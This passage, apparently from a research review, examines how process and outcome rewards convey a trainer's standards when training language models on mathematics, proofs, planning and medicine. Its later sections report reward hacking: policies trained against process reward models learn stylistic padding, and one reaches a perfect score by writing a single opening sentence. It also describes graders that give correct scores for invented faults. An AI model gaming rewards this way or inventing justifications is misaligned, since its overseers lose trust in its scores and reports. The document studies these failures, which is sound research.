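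For each possible step in each situation, we can calculate the ratio of how often the policy π takes that step there to how often the policy that produced the data did. C is the largest of these ratios. The coverage assumption is that C is not too large, so the data must include reasonable numbers of the steps that π would take.

The learner can then fill in the missing step rewards and apply any method designed for step-level data. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome feedback is statistically no harder to learn from than step feedback, apart from factors that grow as a power of the number of steps. Those factors can be substantial, since doubling the number of steps with C fixed requires eight times as many labels for the same bound. Jia and colleagues think any performance gap in practice probably comes from the training algorithms.

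Earlier analyses often relied on coverage of whole solutions, which is a much stronger requirement. In a ten-step task, for example, the data policy might choose between two options at random at each step, while π always takes the first. If the choices don't affect which situation comes next, π takes each of its steps twice as often as the data policy does, so C is 2. But the data policy produces π's whole solution only once in 1,024 attempts on average, so the ratio for whole solutions is 1,024.

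Language models lose most of this benefit. When a model writes text, its situation is everything written so far, so the last situation contains almost the whole solution. Jia and colleagues point out that this makes the two kinds of coverage essentially the same. In the example, C would rise to 1,024. The same coverage problem affects step feedback, so the comparison between the two kinds of feedback still holds, but the guarantee may require an impractical amount of data for both.

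The theorem also concerns how much reward a policy earns, which a learner can predict without knowing what each step is worth. Suppose every solution consists of a set-up and a calculation. If a learner overestimates the reward for every set-up by 0.2 and underestimates the reward for every calculation by 0.2, its totals will still be correct, so it will still rank policies correctly and more outcome data won't expose the mistake. A person who read the fitted rewards as the trainer's standards would think the trainer cared more about set-ups than it did.

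An answer key gives even less information than the theorem assumes. When a trainer deducts points for an unclear step, the sum of the step rewards falls, but a score based on the answer key stays the same.

The paper's second result concerns step rewards calculated from the chance of success. For a given solver, the advantage of a step is the expected result after the step minus the expected result before it. (Researchers often estimate these values by having a model finish the solution many times, as they do to make rollout labels.) Jia and colleagues prove that using the advantage as the step reward leads to the same best policy as the original reward, whichever solver supplies the estimates. Using only the expected result after the step can lead to a worse policy.

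Many different sets of step scores are equally good for finding the best policy, because the scores can be based on any solver's chance of success. A line that compresses several steps of algebra might lower a weak solver's chance from 50% to 30%, because it can't continue from there, but raise a strong solver's from 85% to 90%. The line would then get a negative score based on the weak solver and a positive one based on the strong solver. Neither score shows whether the trainer would have accepted the line.

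### A judge trained only on outcome verdicts

In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), Fan, Cong and colleagues obtained much better step labels from outcomes. Their method, Thinking-Induced Process Supervision (TIPS), trains a language model as a judge. The judge reads a problem and a solution divided into paragraphs, and writes out its reasoning. It then labels each paragraph valid or invalid and predicts whether the final answer is correct.

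The reward is 1 if the prediction about the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of the paragraph labels. But GRPO, the training method DeepSeek used, applies the resulting advantage to everything the judge wrote, including the reasoning and the paragraph labels. If careful checking of steps tends to produce better predictions, training reinforces the checking too. After training, the researchers use the paragraph labels as step-level feedback.

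One of their examples is a solution that evaluates 0 raised to an enormous positive power. It cites the rule that any positive integer to the power 0 is 1, and concludes that the answer is 1. The judge notices that the solution applied the rule backwards, rejects that paragraph and predicts that the final answer is wrong. The model in this example had not yet gone through TIPS training, so the method starts from an ability the model already has.

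Fan and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much the judge's reasoning must reveal about the steps:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

Z is the judge's written reasoning, Y is the set of true step labels, D is the true outcome, and R is the model's internal representation of the problem and solution before it starts to write. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the outcome at that point. The second depends on the judge's error rate, P_e, and the third is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the step labels were known. If the first term is 1 bit, the judge is wrong 10% of the time (making the second term 0.47 bits), and the third term is 0.1 bits, the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps.

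Since the outcome has only two values, this guarantee is at most one bit, but locating the first error in a ten-step solution can take up to 3.46 bits. The theorem therefore can't fully explain how well the trained judge locates errors. It also holds for any kind of step label, so Y could record only whether each step is clearly written. If clarity is unrelated to the answer, the third term equals the first and the guarantee disappears.

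The main test was ProcessBench, where a judge must find the first wrong step in a solution or say there is none. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. Qwen is Alibaba's family of language models, and its "Thinking" versions write longer reasoning before they answer.

| Judge | Labels used to train it as a judge | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None | 63.8 |
| The same model with *AutoPSV* | 197,000 outcomes | 45.3 |
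| The same model with TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | None | 60.3 |
| The same model with TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Human step labels from PRM800K | 56.5 |
| OpenAI's o1-mini | None | 87.9 |

The model trained on human step labels is older and doesn't write out its reasoning, so its low score isn't a fair measure of how well human labels can train a model. The comparison with *AutoPSV* is more informative because both methods used the same model and only outcome labels. Written reasoning seems to matter a great deal. TIPS training raised F1 by 13.9 points when the judge wrote out its reasoning before giving its labels, but by only 0.7 points when it didn't.

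Better mathematics alone doesn't explain the improvement. The team also gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct ordinary outcome training, rewarding it for solving problems correctly. It became slightly better at the 2026 AIME, but its score on ProcessBench, which tests how well a model judges steps, fell from 63.8 to 62.8.

However, better step labels barely improved the choice of solutions. When the Thinking model picked one of eight solutions to each problem, it chose correctly 72.8% of the time before TIPS and 73.3% afterwards.

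### The standard in the prompt

In TIPS, the researchers state their norms in the judge's prompt, so the results don't show that a judge can discover a trainer's norms from outcomes. They tell the judge to reject a paragraph that is incorrect, unsupported or dependent on an earlier incorrect paragraph. "Unsupported" already goes beyond truth, since a statement can be true even if the solution doesn't justify it. The outcome rewards appear to make the judge better at applying these norms.

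A different instruction could produce different labels from the same outcomes. If the prompt had also included a rule to reject steps that need paper and pencil, no reward would have corrected a judge that ignored the rule or applied it far too strictly. Fan and colleagues did not test such an instruction.

The outcome reward doesn't always keep the step labels accurate, even for validity. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model, quickly got better at predicting outcomes, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. The researchers think the model learned a shortcut for telling that a solution was wrong without properly finding the error. They suggest stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and the judge's responses get shorter.

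Two annotators with PhD-level training also checked the judgments that the TIPS version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct made on 60 solutions. The model located the first error correctly in 47 of them, but its explanation was accurate in only 38 of those 47. In the other nine, the label alone would have suggested a better understanding of the error than the model had shown.

Transfer from outcomes to steps was weaker for agents, which carry out tasks with tools. On a benchmark of agent behaviour, TIPS raised the Thinking model's accuracy at finding the first error from 43.7% to 49.1%. Fan and colleagues explain that an agent can fail because it never took a necessary action or gathered too little evidence, which leaves no clearly invalid step to find. They advise against treating TIPS labels as ground truth in high-stakes settings.

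### What right answers leave open

R1-Zero, a DeepSeek model rewarded only for its answers and format, shows what happens to standards that the reward doesn't cover. It learned habits that many teachers would approve of. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" hardly appeared at first and became much more common after about 8,000 training steps. Word counts can't prove that the model was checking its work, but the trend fits a reward that favours catching one's own mistakes.

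But R1-Zero didn't learn to keep to one language. DeepSeek thinks the model may have mixed English and Chinese because its base model was trained mostly on text in those two languages.

DeepSeek introduced a language-consistency reward for R1 that scores a solution by the share of its words in the question's language, so a solution with 90 English words out of 100 gets 0.9 for an English question. DeepSeek added this score directly to the rest of the reward, in which a right answer was worth 1. A right answer with reasoning entirely in the wrong language could therefore earn no more than a wrong answer with reasoning entirely in the right one. The language reward doesn't measure whether the reasoning is clear, so a confusing solution written entirely in English still gets the full language score for an English question.

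To test how this reward affected performance, DeepSeek trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model both with and without it. The reward kept the model's language consistent, whereas the model trained without it mixed languages more and more as training went on. Performance with the reward was about the same on a mathematics benchmark but lower on a coding benchmark, by an amount that DeepSeek describes only as slight. The effect on the much larger R1 could be different.

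It is unclear why mixing increased without the reward. Switching languages might have helped the model slightly, which would fit the coding result. Or the model's style might have drifted because no reward constrained it. In either case, answer checks gave the model no signal that its trainer wanted one language.

DeepSeek had to supply other standards separately too. People rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural, conversational style, a language model used these examples to rewrite more, and people checked the results. The company preferred reasoning in the first person because users find it more engaging, though it acknowledges that this may lead them to trust the model too much. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". When DeepSeek later collected about 600,000 reasoning examples, it kept only those with correct results and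 removed any with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

An early version of R1 trained on the rewritten examples solved 59.0% of the AIME problems, well below R1-Zero's 77.9%, although it was much better at following instructions. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small number of examples. The finished R1 reached 79.8% after further training, so the human style did not keep it from scoring well.

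### Which standards can outcomes teach?

A system can learn a standard from outcome feedback to the extent that following it changes the outcome.

| Standard | Effect on the answer | Can an answer key teach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Each step is true and follows from the others | A wrong step often spoils the answer | Largely, if lucky answers are rare |
| The solver checks earlier work | Checking can catch mistakes | Yes, if it raises the success rate |
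| The reasoning is clear and in one language | Little or none | No |
| Every inference has a written reason | None, if the inference is right | No |
| The solver doesn't use certain shortcuts | A forbidden shortcut may still work | No, and it may teach the opposite |

Shortcuts are a particular problem with multiple-choice questions, such as DeepSeek's 22,000 training questions in science. Each has four to eight options, so a random guess is right between 12.5% and 25% of the time. A solver might also discard every option with the wrong physical units and choose the only one left. Some teachers would admire this and others would insist on a derivation, but a correct answer earns the same reward either way. If elimination succeeds more often than derivation, training will favour it even if the trainer would object.

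A learner that knows which problems, answer key and required format a trainer chose can draw some conclusions about the trainer, although the key's verdicts don't reveal the trainer's norms. DeepSeek's hidden tests for programming problems check efficiency as well as correctness, so a program that gives the right output too slowly can fail. DeepSeek therefore built a standard for good solutions into the key, although the tests don't assess whether a person could read the program. The format reward shows that DeepSeek wanted the reasoning separate from the answer, but not what it wanted the reasoning to be like.

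A single score for a whole response can also reflect a standard for reasoning if the grader reads the steps. When DeepSeek trained R1 to be helpful, its reward model scored only the final summary, to minimize interference with the reasoning. Its safety reward model scored the reasoning as well. Unlike an answer key, it could therefore give a lower reward for harmful content in an intermediate step, even if the summary was harmless.

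Conclusions from the choice of problems are less reliable. DeepSeek says it left proofs out of its 26,000 mathematics problems because it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct. A learner that did not know this might infer that the company cared about results and not about rigorous argument.

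## What do step labels reveal when a program or a model writes them?

Labeling steps by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers have developed automatic methods. Some have a model finish the solution many times, some use a proof assistant or a planner, and others ask a language model to judge each step, with or without a written rubric. These labels can be accurate about a solution and still reveal little about the trainer, because a label can reveal a standard only if that standard helped determine the label.

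### Rollouts: can a model still reach the answer?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". To measure it, they cut a solution off after the step and had a language model, the completer, finish it N times. A program compared the final answers with the answer key, and the researchers calculated the label in one of two ways:

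soft label = (continuations with the right answer) / N

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation has the right answer, otherwise 0

With N = 8, they labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems without asking anyone to judge a step.

These labels can differ sharply from a rater's, as two steps with invented counts show.

| Step | True? | Continuations with the right answer | Soft label | Hard label |
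|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Four pens at $3 each cost $13." | No | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| "tan 100° = sin 100° / cos 100°" | Yes | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The pen problem asks for the change from $20. Most continuations recalculate the price as $12 and reach the right answer, $8. The other step is a sensible start on simplifying tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which the policy in Lightman and colleagues' study solved about once in a thousand attempts. If the completer does no better from this step, there is about a 99% chance that all eight continuations will fail (0.999⁸ = 0.992). A rater who judged only whether each step was true would reverse both hard labels.

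Hard labels can become less accurate as the number of continuations grows. If a completer recovers from a false step 20% of the time, the probability that at least one continuation succeeds is 0.59 with four continuations and 0.83 with eight. When Wang and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand, they found that hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations but less accurate with larger numbers, as more false steps passed. Soft labels moved closer to the human labels as the number of continuations grew.

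The labels also depended on the completer. Larger completers produced better labels, and one that hadn't trained on the questions being tested produced markedly worse ones. A rollout label therefore measures how useful a step is to one particular model. A learner who already knows the completer and the answer key learns nothing about the trainer's standards from these labels, as with an answer check.

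Such labels can still improve a policy. When the researchers used a PRM trained on hard labels as the reward, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.9% to 84.1%. With an ORM as the reward, it rose to 81.8%.

Running continuations from every step takes a lot of computing power. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced the number of continuations by using a binary search for the first error. Their method, OmegaPRM, takes a solution with a wrong answer and runs continuations from the midpoint. If any continuation reaches the correct answer, the search moves to the second half of the solution. Otherwise, it moves to the first half. If an eight-step solution first goes wrong at step 7, the method tests it after steps 4, 6 and 7. With eight continuations per test, that takes 24 continuations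 instead of 64.

The Google DeepMind team collected 1.5 million labels this way. Gemini Pro's accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 51% to 69.4% when the resulting PRM weighted a vote among many solutions, so the gain includes the benefit of voting. The search also relies on continuations not recovering from errors. If step 2 is false but one continuation from step 4 corrects the error, the search moves to the second half of the solution and can no longer find the first error.

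### Rollouts compared with judges and people

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models trained on different labels. The team at Alibaba's Qwen group labelled the same 860,000 solutions once with rollouts and once with a language model as judge. They also trained a reward model on OpenAI's human labels, which cover different solutions.

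| Source of labels | Training examples | Finding the first error (ProcessBench F1) | Right answers, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best results for finding errors, even with far fewer examples, but the worst for choosing solutions. All three reward models did slightly worse than a majority vote, which scored 66.2%.

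The rollout model was weak at finding errors mainly on hard problems. It had the highest F1 of the three on GSM8K, but on olympiad problems it passed only 41.3% of the faultless solutions, versus 97.1% for the model trained on the judge's labels and 87.3% for the one trained on human labels. This is the mistake in the tan 100° example, where a valid step looks bad because the rest is difficult. Rollout labels can also err in the other direction. A reward model trained on the smaller public *Math-Shepherd* dataset passed 93.8% of the faultless olympiad solutions but located only 7.4% of the errors.

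Zhang, Zheng and colleagues attribute the reversed order in the last column to the fact that best-of-8 tests count only final answers, so rejecting a right answer with bad reasoning doesn't improve a reward model's score. When they tested such solutions separately, the model trained on *Math-Shepherd* data located the wrong step in 3.8% of them on average, against 38.2% for the model trained on human labels. These are also the solutions where a trainer's standards can contradict the answer key, so a learner with rollout labels misses most of the evidence about those standards.

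Some publicly released PRMs behave much like ORMs. Four of those the team examined, including one trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels, gave more than 40% of solutions their lowest step score at the final step, which usually states the answer. When a system scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step, the answer therefore often determines the score.

### Proof assistants: do the rules allow the step?

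A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a proof is a series of commands called tactics. Each tactic either proves the current goal or breaks it into smaller goals. Lean checks each tactic against the rules of its logic and records any errors.

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) turns these checks into step rewards. If a proof passes, every tactic scores 1. If it fails, the tactics before the first error get one fixed score, and the faulty tactic and all later ones get another. Training adds this signal to GRPO's usual outcome advantage, but only at the first token of each tactic.

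The researchers applied the method to STP-Lean, an existing model for writing formal proofs.

| Benchmark of formal theorems | Attempts per theorem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F | 32 | 55.9% | 57.1% |
| MiniF2F | 64 | 56.7% | 59.2% |
| ProofNet | 32 | 17.2% | 18.6% |
| ProofNet | 64 | 19.1% | 19.0% |

These gains are measured from before any of this training, so they include the effect of the outcome reward. Kim and Yun report that step rewards also beat outcome-only training in most settings.

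Anyone can read Lean's rules and run the checker, so a Lean error reveals only that the trainer chose Lean. Lean checks whether each step is correct, but not whether it brings the proof closer to completion. For example, it would accept a tactic that rewrites a + b as b + a and another that changes it back. If the proof later succeeds, both tactics receive the full score of 1.

The reward depends on both Lean's check of the proof and rules that Kim and Yun chose. They mark a tactic after the first error as failed even if it contains no error of its own, because the model wrote it as a continuation of an invalid proof. They also chose the scores for failed proofs.

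*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) describes an attempt to reward more than soundness. One reward rated tactics by how much they automate, and another compared the number of open goals before and after each tactic. Both did slightly worse than a plain reward for success or failure, which reached 68.4%. A third reward, based on the number of tactics, brought slight gains. The number of open goals is a crude measure of progress because a proof by cases begins by creating more of them.

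### Planners: does the step bring the goal closer?

In a planning problem, a solver looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) describes such problems precisely enough for a program to find the shortest plan. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) used PDDL to grade actions on a five-point scale. One of their 11 problem types is Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The examples below are invented.

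| Category | Score | Example from Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Not executable | 0 | Pushing a box into a wall |
| Dead end | 0.25 | Pushing a box into a corner where it gets stuck |
| Backtracking | 0.5 | Stepping away from a box and having to step back |
| Suboptimal | 0.75 | Taking a longer route that never returns to an earlier position |
| Optimal | 1 | Taking a step that belongs to a shortest plan |

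At each point in a problem, Pisano and Navigli's program grades several randomly chosen actions and translates them into English. It then takes the best action and repeats until it reaches the goal. The program produced 984,974 graded steps from 14,714 problems. Pisano and Navigli found that adding these steps to PRM800K or *Math-Shepherd* data improved reward models on mathematical and other reasoning benchmarks.

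The planner determines an action's category, but people chose the categories and their scores. Pisano and Navigli acknowledge that planning has no universally accepted classification of actions. Another trainer might rank a dead end below an impossible action, because a dead end ruins the plan while an impossible action changes nothing. The scale also penalises detours, whereas OpenAI's labellers could give their top mark to a reasonable attempt that later failed.

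A learner can therefore infer a human preference from very few of these labels. The planner applies the categories consistently, so a learner who knows them would need only one labelled action from each to recover the whole scale. But the learner can't tell from the labels how the trainer would want an argument explained, because the program that translates the actions also determines their wording.

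### Model judges: what does the model consider valid?

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model, to produce the judge's labels in their comparison. They prompted it to check whether each paragraph is "logically and mathematically valid", explain any error and stop at the first one. The prompt has no rule about how large a gap a solution may leave, how long a step may take to check or whether a step that adds nothing is a fault.

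OpenAI's rule for the x² + x = 0 example put the error at the final answer, not at the line that divides by x. A judge without such a rule could mark either line, depending on what it learned in training. Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit preferences from pretraining, which suggests that some of that learning may come from text nobody selected as a guide to good reasoning.

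One model can be lenient and another strict when judging the same solutions. On the olympiad problems in ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct passed 92.6% of the error-free solutions and located 38.7% of the errors. QwQ-32B-Preview, another Alibaba model, passed only 54.6% but located 61.4%. As with human raters, the figures don't show whether the models disagree about what a proof needs or make different mistakes. Either way, a trainer who switches from one model to the other changes the labels, even if the trainer's own standards stay the same.

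A learner can therefore infer little about the trainer from these labels beyond the choice of judge and one short instruction. In the TIPS study, the researchers also instructed the judge to reject unsupported statements, so they set somewhat more of the standard themselves.

A reward model can also be less accurate than the judge whose labels it learns from. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 61.2 on ProcessBench when it judged solutions directly, but the 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on its labels scored 46.5.

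To improve the labels, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues kept only solutions for which the judge and the rollouts gave the same location for the error. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained, and a reward model trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. With more data and the same filter, their 7-billion-parameter PRM reached an F1 of 73.5, compared with 56.5 for a PRM trained on human labels.

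The filter probably removes some standards along with the mistakes. If the judge rejects a correct step because it is poorly explained, but the completer can still reach the answer from it, the two methods disagree and the filter discards the solution. The remaining labels would mostly mark steps that both break the rules of mathematics and prevent the completer from reaching the answer.

### Rubrics: standards in words

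A trainer can give the judge more of its own norm by writing the criteria down. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FaithMed*, did this for models that answer medical questions by searching for evidence. With clinicians, they wrote criteria for five parts of evidence-based medicine:

- **Ask:** turn the case into a clear clinical question.
- **Acquire:** search for relevant evidence.
- **Appraise:** consider whether the evidence supports the claim.
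- **Apply:** relate the evidence to this patient.
- **Assess:** review the reasoning and the decision.

Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite marks each criterion as met or unmet. It applies only the criteria relevant to the step, so it checks a search against Acquire and a final answer against Assess. Training combines the results with the outcome:

advantage of a step = outcome advantage + 0.05 × rubric advantage

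The rubric advantage compares a step with others that the model wrote in a similar situation, such as after finding similar evidence.

| Training | Accuracy, 1.7 billion parameters | Accuracy, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Outcomes and one rubric score for the whole attempt | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Outcomes and rubric scores for each step | 47.8% | 61.2% |

These are averages over seven medical benchmarks. Almost all of the gain came from assigning the scores to individual steps. With one score for the whole attempt, an early search could lose credit because of a poorly reasoned final answer.

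The final rubric is a revised version of what the clinicians wrote. Zhang, Sun and colleagues began with 26 criteria and tested them on 300 solutions from a stronger model. They merged criteria that gave very similar results, rewrote those that seldom applied, and removed any that more than 95% or fewer than 5% of the solutions met. After three rounds, 15 criteria remained, and a medical expert then edited them.

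Choosing criteria this way makes sense for training, since a criterion that every solution meets can't help the model distinguish between solutions. But it leaves the rubric incomplete as a record of the clinicians' standards. A requirement they consider essential could be dropped because the stronger model almost always satisfies it, and a learner reading the rubric wouldn't know it had been removed.

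Some criteria also require visible evidence of good reasoning. To pass the check for premature closure, a solution must name a tempting diagnosis, cite a clue against it and switch to a better one. A model that identifies the right diagnosis without considering another can't meet this criterion. The researchers warn that models may learn to satisfy the rubric without eliminating unsupported claims.

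### Checking the grader

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a rubric to train a model that writes mathematical proofs. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a generally correct one with minor errors or omitted details scores 0.5, and one with fatal errors or severe omissions scores 0. The grading model writes an analysis of the key steps but scores the proof as a whole.

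The rubric sets a strict standard of explanation. A proof can't score 1 if it relies on a result from a published paper without proving that result too. Many mathematicians would accept a citation in place of the proof, and a learner who saw only scores might need many examples to learn that this trainer doesn't.

Experts scored an initial set of proofs, and the grader earned a reward for matching their scores:

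score reward = 1 − |grader's score − expert's score|

The researchers noticed that a grader could earn the full reward by giving the right score for an invented reason. If an expert gave a proof 0.5 because it missed a case, the grader could also give it 0.5 but blame a calculation that was correct. A learner reading the grader's analysis would then misunderstand both the error and the standard.

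They therefore trained another model to check whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. They multiplied the grader's reward for its score by the quality of its analysis, so an entirely invented complaint received no reward. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The checking model produced these quality figures, so they aren't an independent human assessment.

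In the last two rounds of training, the system labelled new proofs without human annotators. The grader analysed each proof several times, and the checking model reviewed any reported faults. If the checking model confirmed enough of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof received that score. It received 1 only if no analysis found a genuine fault. A few confirmed objections could outweigh many approvals, a strict rule that isn't in the rubric. Shao, Luo and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment but don't give a figure.

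The prompt for the proof-writing model also contains the rubric, which the researchers describe as making the model "explicitly aware of its reward function". The model grades its own proof too, and this self-assessment accounts for 24% of its reward. Because the model has the trainer's stated norms before it receives any feedback, its scores can reveal only what the rubric's wording leaves open, such as how much detail a proof can omit before it loses half a point.

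| Source of labels | Norm carried | What it reveals about a human trainer | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | Usefulness to the completer | Almost nothing | Passing false steps the completer can repair, and failing valid steps on hard problems |
| Proof assistant | Published rules of logic | The choice of rule system | Accepting sound steps that lead nowhere |
| Planner | Progress towards a goal, on a scale people chose | How the trainer ranks different kinds of poor step | Treating a debatable ranking as exact |
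| Model judge without detailed criteria | The judge's own idea of validity | The choice of judge and a short instruction | Missing errors or rejecting sound steps |
| Model judge with a rubric | Written criteria, as the judge interprets them | The standards the trainer put into words and kept | Inventing faults, or rewarding signs of good reasoning without the substance |

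## Does a trained system learn the standard or something that merely goes with it?

The learner in the three-norm example had a short list of norms its trainer might hold, but a real reward model has no such list. It fits whatever patterns in the text predict the labels, and a pattern can predict the labels without being the reason for them. For example, if raters reject steps that they can't check without paper, many of those steps will contain long formulas. A reward model that only penalised long formulas would reproduce most of the labels. But it would also reject a long formula that a reader can confirm at a glance, and accept a short line that skips a page of working.

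Training a policy on the reward model's scores can magnify the reward model's errors. Suppose a rater would judge two solutions equally good, but the reward model scores one of them 0.2 higher for its style. Reinforcement learning aims for a policy that weights each solution by exp(β · r), where r is the solution's reward and β sets how strongly reward counts. With β at 20, the 0.2 difference multiplies the odds of the policy writing the higher-scoring solution rather than the other by about 55. A flaw in the reward model that rarely mattered in the solutions people labelled can then affect most of what the policy writes.

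### Rewording solutions and inserting errors

One way to test what a PRM has learned is to change a solution in a known way and see whether the PRM's score moves. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) did this with ProcessBench solutions in *Reward Under Attack*. They had GPT-4o make eight kinds of change, four that kept the reasoning intact and four that should have lowered the score. The table shows the average change in score for five of them, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The Qwen model is the 7-billion-parameter PRM that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained on labels where a model judge and rollouts agreed. The Skywork model, also public, estimates the chance of reaching the right answer.

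| Change to the solution or question | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Unsupported assumption added to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Numbers in the question changed, solution left as it was | −0.85 | −0.45 |

Changes in wording had little effect on either PRM's scores. Inserted errors lowered the Qwen model's scores sharply on average, though unevenly. An unsupported assumption lowered many solutions' scores by almost a full point but barely changed a substantial number of others. The Skywork model lowered its scores only slightly for such assumptions.

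Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs work as "fluency detectors" and don't verify reasoning. These results alone don't fully support that conclusion, because the Qwen model heavily penalised most of the damaged solutions. The Skywork model's small penalty may also partly reflect its standard. In one example, GPT-4o inserted the assumption that two numbers are greater than 20 into a problem about remainders. A rater who requires support for every statement would reject that step, but the Skywork model predicts whether a solution will reach the right answer, and this one still could. People reviewed only the changes that moved a score by more than 0.5, so the apparent misses had only an automatic check, and some of those solutions may not have contained a real error.

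### Repeating and reordering steps

In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) changed the structure of solutions without changing the final answers. They had a language model write five solutions to each of 1,000 problems and insert a plausible error into half of the solutions. They then added redundant steps, reordered steps where the logic allowed it, or inserted words such as "clearly". After filtering, 4,687 solutions remained.

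They measured how closely each PRM's scores correlated with whether the final answer was right, and how much that correlation fell after each change. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relation.

| Scorer | Correlation before | Drop: redundant steps | Drop: new order | Drop: confident words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Math-Shepherd* PRM | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.011 |
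| Qwen PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| Skywork PRM | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 0.020 |
| DeepSeek PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| Llama-3-8B as a judge | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.006 |

A fifth PRM's correlation was only 0.100 to begin with, so it had little room to fall. Confident wording had little effect on any of the PRMs, but structure mattered, and each PRM had its own weakness. The Qwen model had the highest correlation on unaltered solutions, yet redundant steps raised its score by more than 10% for 47.6% of solutions. The language model that judged solutions directly was the least affected, though less accurate than the four PRMs in the table at the start.

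Part of the problem with redundant steps lies in the way step scores become one number. If the score of a solution is the average of its k steps, adding m more changes it by

change = m / (k + m) · (average score of the added steps − average score of the original steps)

Adding four restatements that score 0.95 each to four steps that average 0.70 would raise the average to 0.825. Multiplying the scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, or taking the lowest one would remove this direct benefit, because an extra step can't raise a product of probabilities or a minimum. Adding steps could still help indirectly by changing how the PRM scores later ones.

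Whether a score should stay the same also depends on the trainer's standards. Under OpenAI's instructions, repetition received a lower mark than progress, so a PRM that had learned them well would score a padded solution lower. A trainer who cares about clarity might dislike a valid but awkward order. When the three annotators checked 500 altered solutions, 11.3% of the reordered ones no longer made sense. The researchers removed the faulty ones they found, but some probably remained among the unchecked solutions, and a PRM would have been right to mark those down.

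### Training a policy against a PRM

Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, using PRM scores as the only reward. They wanted to see what happens when training pushes a policy toward high scores, which fixed test solutions can't show.

When the policy was trained with a small Skywork process reward model (PRM), its average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8. It wrote elaborate solutions, but the share of right answers never exceeded 3–4%.

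To find out how much of the higher score came from style, the researchers had GPT-4o rephrase solutions to the 2025 AIME without changing the mathematics. The average score had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 during training, and rephrasing the trained policy's solutions lowered it to 0.472. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The researchers attribute the other 57% to content, but this doesn't mean the reasoning had become valid, because accuracy on the training problems had barely changed.

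The drop after rephrasing is much larger than any drop in the earlier test of wording. That test used a bigger Skywork model, which might explain some of the difference. A more likely reason is that the phrases that raise the score most are rare in ordinary solutions but became common during training. A PRM can therefore appear insensitive to style on a benchmark and still reward a policy for style during training.

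The Qwen PRM failed differently. Its score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps while accuracy fell to zero, because the policy answered every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Each solution received the score of its weakest step, and this step contains no mistake. Here the reward model had learned to find errors and did not confuse them with good style, but the reward left out the requirement that a solution should make progress. OpenAI's final scoring also left this out by counting neutral steps as good, but that did no harm because the team used the scores only to choose among finished solutions.

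The experiment was small, and its policy was too weak to solve many AIME problems under any reward. A stronger policy might have earned high scores more easily by solving them. But when Agrawal and colleagues trained on multiplied PRM scores alone, they similarly saw PRM scores rise while the answer checker's results stayed flat. They also found that PRM scores separated right from wrong solutions fairly well on MATH problems but much less well on harder ones, where many right solutions scored low. These harder problems are also where training most needs a PRM, because the policy most often gets no reward from the answer check.

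VeriGate offers some protection because it standardises the summed step scores within each group. If a stylistic habit adds the same amount to every sum in a group, or multiplies them all by the same positive number, the advantages don't change, so the policy gains nothing from the habit.

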